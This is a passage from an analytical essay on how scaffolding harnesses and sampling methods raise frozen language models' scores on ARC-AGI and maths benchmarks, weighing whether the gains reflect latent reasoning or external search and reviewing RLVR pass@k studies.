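That leaves a gap of 16.4 points between a grid drawn after a short analysis and a single program written after long exploration. Moghe and Chin did not test a version that explores and then draws the grid directly, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from exploring and how much from writing code that the harness could test.

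Adding explorers raised the score more than adding definers did. The best score was 45.5% with one explorer, 52.75% with two and 57.5% with five. Each definer after the third added less than a point.

Moghe and Chin also removed two features from the pipeline. The first was the definers' scratchpad, a tool for writing down thoughts that no other part of the harness reads. Without it, the score fell by 5.75 points and the cost by about a third. The scratchpad may help because it keeps rough thoughts separate from the answer, or just because the model writes more before it commits to a program, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

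Removing the feedback on failed examples lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could be chance. Revision added 12 to 15 points in Greenblatt's test and in Qiu and colleagues' tests of the Gemini models. The pipeline allows only one revision, and only for programs that already pass half of the pairs. When one program fails, there are also four others to choose from. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about harnesses that revise repeatedly.

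### Missing rules and poor choices

The pass@k analysis of the pipeline showed that its five programs included a correct one on only about 60.5% of tasks, and that its selection method already solved nearly all of those. Moghe and Chin therefore designed the orchestrator to generate new candidate programs, but kept the same selection method. If the new candidates were better, the accuracy of a randomly chosen program should rise along with the final score. That accuracy rose 9.8 points, from 46.4% to 56.2%, almost exactly as much as the final score. The share of tasks with at least one correct program also rose, to about 71%.

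The result supports the diagnosis, but the test was not very demanding. The selection method had not changed, so better selection was never a likely explanation. The orchestrator also cost two and a half times as much and allowed many more revisions, and either difference could have produced better candidates without new exploration.

Records of individual runs give some evidence that exploring again helped. The orchestrator solved 45 tasks that the pipeline had missed and failed on six that the pipeline had solved. For 31 of the 45, the definer that wrote the successful program had ordered more exploration.

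One of these was the task about a border around nested shapes, where four of the orchestrator's five programs used the same wrong formula, which fits every demonstration pair. In the pipeline, all five definers had chosen that formula, and feedback on failed examples could not have helped them because the formula fails on none. The orchestrator's fifth definer doubted its own explanation and asked for new explorers to consider whether the rule treats squares and rectangles differently. They found the right rule, even though the request wrongly described the gap between the shapes as always one cell, when it was two cells in three of the five pairs.

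But definers request more exploration when they are making little progress, so on hard tasks many of them will have done so whether or not it helped. In 14 of the 45 cases, the winning definer had not requested any. About a quarter of the orchestrator's definers reached the step limit without reproducing a single demonstration pair, even after an average of 4.6 programs and 2.2 requests for new explorers. Running the orchestrator without re-exploration would show how much the feature adds, but Moghe and Chin left that test out because of its cost.

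### A second model

To see whether the gains depended on DeepSeek, Moghe and Chin repeated the comparison with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from another family. Limits on access to Qwen restricted this test to 99 tasks and three definers, so they compared it with V3.2 under the same conditions:

| System | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Analysis, then grid | 32.3% | 28.3% |
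| Pipeline | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| Orchestrator | 69.7% | 54.5% |

The four systems rank in the same order with both models. Qwen gains only six tasks from the last step, and the confidence interval for that gain reaches down to zero.

Moghe and Chin take the result as support for their claim that the harness, rather than the specific model, drives the gains. The table only partly supports that claim. The harness helped both models, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model. V3.2 gained 55 points, while Qwen gained 37. Qwen started two points ahead of V3.2 and finished 15 behind, so the starting scores were a poor guide to the final ones.

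### The switch that stayed off

DeepSeek V3.2 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Moghe and Chin turned this mode off in all four systems. That makes the comparison among them fairer, but it doesn't show whether the harness added to the model's abilities or replaced the one they had turned off.

Some results suggest that the harness replaces a thinking mode. Letting the model write an analysis nearly doubled its score for an extra fifth of a cent per task, and removing the definers' scratchpad hurt performance far more than removing feedback. Explorers that write up to 100,000 tokens before any programming begins also do much of what a thinking mode does. But a thinking mode can't run a program on the demonstration pairs, so the harness may well add something that thinking alone would not.

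V3.2's score on the same 400 tasks with thinking on and no harness would show whether the orchestrator adds anything beyond what thinking provides. Moghe and Chin don't report that score, and ARC Prize's *Results* has no entry for V3.2. It lists 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, but that model has different weights, and the score comes from different tasks. If V3.2 reached 67% with thinking on, the orchestrator would only be making up for thinking being turned off. Until someone runs that test, the 52-point jump is only a gain over V3.2 in its weakest mode, with thinking off.

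The same question applies less to harnesses built on models that were already reasoning, such as Grok-4, which gained 10 to 13 points in Berman's and Pang's comparisons.

### The same budget spent on simpler methods

The pipeline costs 125 times as much per task as the grid-only system. The same $0.25 would buy about 60 answers from the second system, enough for a majority vote, but Moghe and Chin did not test one. They also did not give the pipeline the orchestrator's budget. More definers would probably not have closed the gap, since adding them had almost stopped helping. More explorers might have, because going from two to five added nearly five points and the experiment did not test more than five.

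*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares, at equal budgets, two simple methods with systems that improve programs over many generations, as Berman's first harness does. Plain sampling generates many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and then generates another batch. Unlike Berman's harness, it does not favour the programs with the highest scores.

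One test used nine mathematical problems in which a program searches for the best possible value, such as the largest total radius of 26 circles packed into a square. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Plain sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Still, the result casts doubt on the value of ShinkaEvolve's dozens of settings, since sequential sampling has only three.

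Prompts made a large difference too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners of the square. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three without it. If only one system in a comparison gets such hints, the comparison will overstate the benefit of its search method, because some of the gain comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Greenblatt's long handwritten prompts and the hints in Huang and Yang's first olympiad runs cause the same problem.

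How a person states a problem can matter more than either. On one of the nine problems, where lower values are better, automated search had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large.

Revision can still be useful. In ten machine-learning competitions with a time limit of 24 hours each, plain sampling matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE only twice, while sequential sampling did so six times. The two sampling methods differ mainly in whether the model sees its earlier programs, so seeing them evidently helped here, even without a careful choice of which ones to show.

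Equal-budget tests like these reduce the credit due to a harness's design more than they reduce the jump itself, because plain sampling with a verifier is also a simple harness. Gideoni and colleagues left ARC out of their study partly because many of the best ARC systems already work much like the study's baselines. A 40-point jump on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore be real even if half of the harness is unnecessary.

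### When the best harness was only lucky

Gideoni and colleagues also had models design harnesses for the AIME. Each design system proposed harnesses for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, tested them on the 2024 papers, and selected the best one for a final test on the 2025 papers. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 harnesses, and plain sampling tested 50.

Every automatically designed harness lost more than ten points between the 2024 and 2025 exams and finished below a handwritten majority vote. The 2025 exam was probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about five points. The rest of the drop came mostly from selecting harnesses that had scored well by luck. The design systems had scored each harness on only three runs per question, and when Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners on the 2024 exam with ten, the scores fell there too.

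Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a harness needs more than 60 runs per question to bring the standard deviation of its score down to half a point. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation with three runs would be at least 2.2 points. If 50 harnesses were equally good, the one with the highest score would then look about five points better than it was. Adding the five points that the vote lost gives roughly the drop they observed.

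Retesting harnesses before choosing one helps. When Gideoni and colleagues reran the most promising fifth of the plain-sampling harnesses before making their choice, they found one that performed about as well as a majority vote of ten. Under the original procedure, ShinkaEvolve and plain sampling performed about equally, and a single ShinkaEvolve run had a 49% chance of beating a single plain-sampling run.

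Moghe and Chin also chose their settings on the tasks they used for the final score, after comparing 45 versions of the pipeline. Luck probably added much less to their score. The version they chose had the most explorers and the most definers of the 45, so it was the one to expect to score best even before they saw the results. The only other setting they varied, the randomness of the explorers' word choice, had a small effect. They also used 400 tasks instead of 30 questions.

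### Public tasks and withheld tasks

A builder who repeatedly tests a harness on public tasks can fit it to those tasks without meaning to. Withheld tasks provide a check, but a lower score on them doesn't prove that this happened, because the withheld tasks may simply be harder. These systems have scores on both sets:

| System | Test | Public | Semi-private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
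| GPT-4o alone | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Greenblatt's harness with GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 48% | 43% | 5 |
| o3 preview, six samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |
| Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Land's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% | 3.2 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o without a harness scored four points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, so most of the five-point drop with Greenblatt's harness is to be expected. The harness added 39 points on the public tasks and 38 on the semi-private ones, even though the semi-private run was smaller. These results show no sign that tuning on public tasks inflated the jump.

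Land's 3.2-point gap is also too small to show much. If the two sets of 120 tasks were random draws from the same pool, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

Poetiq's 23-point gain with Gemini 3 Pro was measured on semi-private tasks, so memorised solutions to public tasks can't explain it. Many of the highest scores, including those from Imbue, Confluence Labs, Strands Agents and Qiu and colleagues, have not been checked this way.

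Moghe and Chin's scores also come only from public tasks. Those tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, so on the semi-private set the orchestrator would probably score below 67.25% and the grid-only score would fall too. The difference between the two scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score, though nobody has measured it on withheld tasks.

### What the models already know about ARC

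Withheld tasks protect against memorised answers, but they offer less protection if a model has been trained on many similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found evidence of such training while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC. The prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

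They conclude that ARC material is well represented in what the model learned. They cannot tell whether Google included it deliberately or how many points it adds to the score. Knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle, but a model that has seen enough ARC tasks to learn it has probably also seen many of the kinds of rules that ARC uses. The withheld tasks follow the same format and design principles as the public ones.

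Contamination can't create a jump on its own, because a frozen model has the same training on both sides of the comparison, but it can make a jump smaller or larger. If the model has memorized an answer well enough to give it immediately, the baseline rises and the harness has less room to improve the score. If the model has partly memorized a rule and produces it once in 100 attempts, the baseline hardly changes, but a harness that samples and checks 1,000 programs will probably find it.

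Moghe and Chin treat their grid-only score of 15.5% as a rough control for exposure to the benchmark. It would reveal answers that V3.2 can recall at once, but not rules it recalls only after long exploration. They acknowledge that memorisation may have contributed to the scores of all four systems and suggest repeating the experiment on the newer ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

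## Do the jumps reveal reasoning the model already had, or search done outside it?

When a harness solves a puzzle that the model alone usually fails, some researchers conclude that it has brought out latent reasoning, meaning an ability the model already had. Others conclude that the harness solved the puzzle by searching. The same score can support both conclusions, because "latent reasoning" can refer to three different claims:

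1. The model sometimes produces the right answer.
2. It can also recognise the right answer without outside help, such as running code or consulting an answer key.
3. It does both within a modest number of tries.

The first claim is easy to satisfy, since almost any model will produce almost any answer eventually. The third is closest to what people usually mean when they say that someone can solve a problem. The systems described so far support these claims to different degrees:

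| System | Produces right answers | Recognises them without outside help | Tries per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | On 98.4% of problems | On fewer than half | 10,000 |
| Greenblatt's harness with GPT-4o | Yes | Not tested | Thousands |
| Pang's harness with Grok-4 | Yes | Not tested | 10 |
| Land's harness with three models | On 144 of 167 public grids | On 128 of those 144 | Up to 29 |
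| Majority vote with gpt-oss-120b on the AIME | Yes | Yes, by counting answers | 512 |
| Huang and Yang's harness | On five of six IMO problems | Yes, with an unknown error rate | Not reported |
| NVIDIA's unchanged checkpoint | On most of 30 problems | Partly, since it accepted 31.6% of wrong proofs | 128 drafts, then revisions |

GPT-4o and Grok-4 might have been able to recognise their own correct programs, because the demonstration pairs were in their prompts. Greenblatt's and Pang's harnesses ran the code instead, because that was cheaper and more reliable. Land's judges come closer to testing the second claim, although some of the candidates they compared came from models that had run code. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is a separate case, because the higher-scoring harness preserved reasoning the model had already done and used fewer tokens.

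### The argument that the harness does the work

In ARC Prize's post on the o3 preview, Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human-written text. A prompt makes the model fetch one and apply it. This can produce great skill at familiar tasks, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires combining several stored programs into a new one. Chollet thought that models such as GPT-4o could not do this in a single reply, and he took their low ARC scores as evidence.

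On this view, a harness that samples thousands of programs makes up for the missing ability by trial and error. The model supplies plausible pieces in many combinations, and running them in the Python interpreter shows which combination works. ARC Prize argues in its post on o1 that a system that needs 100 guesses may appear intelligent without being so. It adds that people see a handful of possible solutions to an ARC task and check those.

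Chollet does not regard all search as a substitute for intelligence. He called the o3 preview a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, although he guessed that it also worked by searching. He wrote that GPT-4 could not have matched its results even with more computing. He seems to credit o3 but not GPT-4o partly because OpenAI built the search into its product, whereas Greenblatt added it to GPT-4o from outside. That is a reasonable way to describe a frozen model, but it makes the answer depend on what one counts as part of the system.

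### What search achieved without a language model

If blind search can solve as many puzzles as a harness with a language model, the model's contribution looks small. ARC Prize wrote in its post on o1 that brute force can solve "at least 50%" of ARC-AGI-1 without any AI, but in its later post on o3 it wrote "up to 50%". Neither post names the brute-force systems or the test set.

The closest match is the 49% of private ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved by at least one entry in the 2020 competition, where most entries were blind searches. If this is the source, no single program scored 49%, which would also explain why Vahdati and colleagues report that scores stayed below 20% until 2024.

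The 49% is more like pass@k than a benchmark score, because reaching it would require knowing which entry to trust on each task. It shows that programs without a language model could, between them, solve about half of the private tasks. Comparing it with Greenblatt's 43% does not show that blind search beat GPT-4o with a harness, because the 43% came from a single system that had to choose its own answers, on a different set of 100 tasks.

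Those programs still contained a lot of human knowledge, because people chose the operations they combined. The DreamCoder attempt, with 77 hand-written functions, solved only 4.5% of the public tasks, so the choice of operations and how a program combines them evidently matter a great deal.

Vahdati and colleagues note that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, which helps explain why enumeration worked so well. With 77 operations, there are 5,929 possible sequences of two, and a computer can try them all quickly, but there are about 457,000 sequences of three and 35 million of four. This kind of search soon becomes impractical for tasks that need more steps, like many of those in ARC-AGI-2.

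These counts are only illustrative. Neither post says how many programs the 2020 entries tried per task, so the counts can't be compared exactly with Greenblatt's 2,048.

### The argument that the model already had the ability

Huang and Yang state the opposite view most directly, writing that strong existing models already have powerful mathematical reasoning capabilities and that checking and revising is essential for turning these "latent capabilities" into rigorous proofs. Their harness supports this view better than any ARC harness does, because the same frozen model produced both the final proof and all the criticism that shaped it, without code or a search engine.

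The third claim is the weak point because the number of runs behind each proof is unknown. If each proof took two or three runs, the model could solve the problem in the ordinary sense. If it took hundreds, and wrong proofs also passed the checks, Huang and Yang contributed to the result by choosing which proof to present.

Greenblatt argues that a few thousand programs would almost never include a right one if GPT-4o had learned nothing from the demonstration pairs. This argument is more limited. It supports the first claim, with a limit on the number of tries, but does not show whether GPT-4o could recognise the right program.

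Moghe and Chin lean toward the opposite view, crediting their gains to the harness, while Land uses judges on the assumption that a right answer is often already among the candidates.

### Eleven bits

An upper bound makes Greenblatt's argument more precise. If each of k independent samples is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is at most k × p. A harness that only chooses among the samples can therefore raise the chance of success at most k-fold, even with a perfect verifier.

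Information theory measures such factors in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Choosing among 2,048 (2^11) samples can add at most 11 bits, and choosing among Land's 29 candidates just under five. The actual gain is often smaller. If a model is right half the time on its first try, a perfect choice among a million samples can at most double its chance of being right, which is a gain of one bit.

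The bound also gives a minimum rate at which the model must write correct programs. If a harness solves a task half the time by choosing among 2,048 independent programs, at least one program in 4,096 must be right on average. Greenblatt's best prompt solved 34% of his public tasks with 2,048 programs written from scratch, so GPT-4o must have reached roughly that rate or better on many of them.

A success rate of one in 4,096 is impressive when compared with random guessing. A 3-by-3 grid in ten colours has a billion possible fillings, so identifying the right one takes about 30 bits of information. Getting it right half the time takes 29 bits. Selection could supply 11 of these, and the model would have to supply the other 18. For a 10-by-10 grid, selection could still supply only 11 bits, and GPT-4o would have to supply about 320, nearly all of the total.

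But random filling is a poor standard, because much of the output is easy to predict. In many tasks, most of it is blank or copied from the input. A simple program that copied a 10-by-10 grid and had to guess only the new colour of one object would have ten options, or 3.3 bits. A model can therefore gain most of the 320 bits without discovering the rule.

Blind enumeration is a fairer standard, since it already produces tidy programs that move, copy and recolour things. Suppose the right rule is one of the 457,000 possible sequences of three operations. A model that writes it once in 4,096 attempts is about 110 times more efficient than picking from them at random, an advantage of nearly seven bits. If the rule takes only two operations, there are only 5,929 possible sequences, and the same success rate is barely better than chance.

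So the same success rate can be strong evidence of latent ability on a complicated task and almost no evidence on a simple one. A real test would have to run an enumeration system and a model harness on the same tasks and count the programs each tried before finding a correct one.

### Why feedback loops escape the bound

The 11-bit bound applies only when the harness chooses among independent samples. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 0 to 999. Ten different guesses without feedback have a 1% chance of including it. If the person says "higher" or "lower" after each guess, ten guesses are enough, because guessing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, and ten halvings reduce 1,000 numbers to one.

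The later guesses succeed because they depend on the replies, and a refinement loop works similarly. After the harness shows a model which cells its program got wrong, the model samples its next program from a different distribution, in which correct programs may be hundreds of times more common. A list of wrong cells can also carry far more than one bit. The bound therefore does not cover Poetiq's loop or the revisions that raised Greenblatt's public score from 37% to 50%.

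In the number game, "higher" or "lower" gives the guesser new information about the hidden number. The ARC loops differ in that their error reports compare a program's output with a demonstration output that was already in the model's prompt. Only the program's output is new, and a careful enough model could work that out by tracing its own code.

In these loops, the interpreter therefore does calculations but adds no new facts about the rule. Supporters of the latent reading can say that the model had all the information it needed, but supporters of the search reading can reply that every solver has that information and that solving the puzzle means working out what follows from it.

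### The need for knowledge of the domain

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues take a third position. They say that AI reasoning systems can now reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the domain well enough and the task gives feedback that software can verify. Refinement can make a model more reliable where it already has the relevant knowledge, but it cannot replace that knowledge. They believe human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

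In December 2024, Chollet wrote that language models without search had no fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle new problems. According to the later report, which softens this account, reasoning systems have shown some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know.

Only the third position predicts that a harness will help a lot where the model knows the domain and hardly at all elsewhere, however many rounds it runs. The results of Qiu and colleagues fit this prediction. Their harness added 22 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but less than two to the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. Vahdati and colleagues also report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

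However, nobody has an independent measure of how well a model's training covers ARC. The weak models may have lacked relevant training, or they may have had as much as Gemini and used it less well. Inferring coverage from scores guarantees that high scores go with good coverage. A proper test would have to measure how well a model's training covers a domain before measuring what a harness adds.

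Chollet and colleagues describe two small systems whose results suggest that some ARC tasks need very little prior knowledge. CompressARC is a network with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. GPT-4o alone solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

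Both systems learn by changing their weights, so their results aren't direct evidence about frozen models. They do show that at least the easier puzzles can be solved without the coverage of a large text collection. Language models may need that coverage because of how they solve the puzzles.

### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Researchers are having a similar argument about how models learn to reason. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. This greatly improves first-try accuracy. RLVR might teach the model new reasoning, or it might make the model more likely to use reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally.

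Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems and prompts, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. If training had taught new reasoning, the trained models should have stayed ahead no matter how many attempts the base models got.

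The trained models did much better with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

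Such counts can include lucky guesses, because 1,024 random guesses per question would find about 19 of the 30 answers. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the questions that the base model could sometimes answer without writing out reasoning, and the pattern remained on the other 18. They also read the solutions to questions that a model got right less than 5% of the time. After excluding one ambiguous AIME question, they found that the base model had a valid solution for five of the remaining six, and for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

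The size of the effect depends on how long the training runs. In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others and on 500 problems from MATH:

| Model | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
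| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, first-try accuracy had more than doubled on both tests, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts had hardly changed, with a one-point rise on MATH. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and all six trained models beat the base model on MATH at 256 attempts. This does not fit the paper's general statement that base models do better when allowed many attempts. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. By step 450, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts.

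Pass@k can also rise a great deal after training. A small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning, while the RLVR methods they tested mostly make existing reasoning more frequent.

For harnesses, the finding supports the first of the three claims about latent reasoning. The base models could produce many answers that seemed to require training. But the correct ones were identified with an answer key, sometimes from more than a thousand attempts, so the result provides little evidence about the other two claims.

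### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers reached through bad reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an attempt as a success only if both its chain of thought (CoT) and its final answer are correct.

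By ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with a version trained by RLVR when both had up to 1,024 attempts. By the stricter measure, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place too late to be in the base model's training data.

The difference was slight on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems, and that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from the training data.

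They also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and invalid reasoning 10% of the time. If a fifth of a model's attempts use valid reasoning, the average success rate is 26%. Training favours attempts that do better than average, so it makes valid reasoning more common even though only the answers are checked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if a particular bad argument often gives the right answer.

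The main weakness of the experiment is the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that classified solutions as valid or invalid. With 1,024 attempts at a problem, a few errors by the judge can change the result for that problem. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and read some of the hardest cases themselves. But repeated checks do not correct a consistent bias. The judge was trained using a reasoning model, so it may be biased toward the long, orderly solutions that trained models write.

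Their result can be true even though Yue and colleagues found valid solutions. A base model may reach most of its right answers to a hard question through bad reasoning and still produce one valid solution in 1,000 attempts. The stricter measure should count that solution too, so the remaining disagreement is about how many problems have one. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of AIME questions, too few to tell.

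### Can training reach problems that the base model never solved?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a more direct test. It retests the model during training on problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these, but could no longer solve some problems that the base model could. The number of problems it can solve can therefore stay level or fall even if training adds new abilities. When training used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

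Part of this could happen without any training. If a model solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Giving the base model a second set of attempts on the problems it failed would help separate such luck from learning. The experiment that trained only on hard problems avoids this difficulty because it compares scores on whole benchmarks.

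A teacher can also help a model solve more problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of a model's ability by repeated sampling, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both first-try accuracy and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because the guidance brings in outside knowledge, as distillation does, the result does not show that a model can make these gains through practice alone.

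*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that by improving simple skills, training creates long chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time would complete it about once in a million attempts. If training raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would complete the solution 12% of the time.

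In that example, the base model could already produce every step, but it would almost never have produced the whole solution in 256 attempts. Researchers looking at the same numbers could therefore call the result either sharpening or a new ability. By the same arithmetic, a harness that checks each step and retries the failures can make a frozen model complete solutions that it would practically never write in one piece.

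*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features inside the network that are linked to reasoning and were absent early in training but clearly present by the end. Many other features existed from the start and only grew stronger. This evidence bears on the dispute only indirectly, because a new feature doesn't necessarily let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

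Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined whether training improves a model's ability to recognise mistakes, which bears on the second claim about latent reasoning. They followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. They planted errors in solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity, using simple classifiers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout. The errors were therefore detectable in the model's internal activity from the start, and did not become easier to detect with training.

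First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% in the same period, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The high starting pass@256 supports them, but its rise also means that training did not narrow what this model could solve, unlike the usual pattern in Yue and colleagues' results. Because training changed the model so little, the experiment was unlikely to detect a change in how the model recognises errors.

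### Finding better answers with the model's own probabilities

The best evidence that the model already had the reasoning would be a method that gets the improvement from a base model without further training, a verifier or an answer key. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes one. A language model assigns a probability to every complete text it could write. The method raises these probabilities to a power, such as 4, and samples texts in proportion to the results, so likely texts become much more common and unlikely ones rarer.

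Ordinary software has a setting called temperature that can make a model choose likely words more often, but it works one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Start A has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. Start B has a probability of 0.6, divided equally among three continuations of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the starts gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so a model at low temperature chooses B more often. Karan and Du's method squares the probabilities of the complete texts instead, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A is chosen more often.

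They think this helps because a wrong step often looks attractive but leads only to unlikely continuations. Listing every possible text is impossible, so the method approaches the right proportions gradually. The model writes a section, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. The software then compares the probabilities of the two versions and usually keeps the more likely one. It repeats this many times before the model moves on to the next section.

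Karan and Du tested three small models on mathematics, programming and science questions. They report that the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, which contains the kind of problem used in that training, and sometimes beat it on other subjects, including programming. Its repeated samples were also more varied than those of the trained models. If this holds in general, a small base model's own probabilities are enough to identify many of its better solutions, which would confirm the second claim. The third claim is less secure because the repeated rewriting takes a lot of computing.

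*Power-SMC* (2026) aims for the same proportions without the repeated rewriting. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original method and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The tests again included MATH500 and programming, so they do not show whether the approach works on harder mathematics.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test on AIME questions, using Karan and Du's original method with the base model Qwen3-4B:

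| Questions | Most likely token at each step | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

On the 2025 questions, the method did better than ordinary sampling but no better than always choosing the most likely token, which takes a single pass. On the larger set, it did no better than either. It also raised the share of replies that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text can be very probable without being useful, so a method that rewards probability may select it. The test covers one small model with a limit of 8,192 tokens per reply, but on these harder questions the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which solutions were right.
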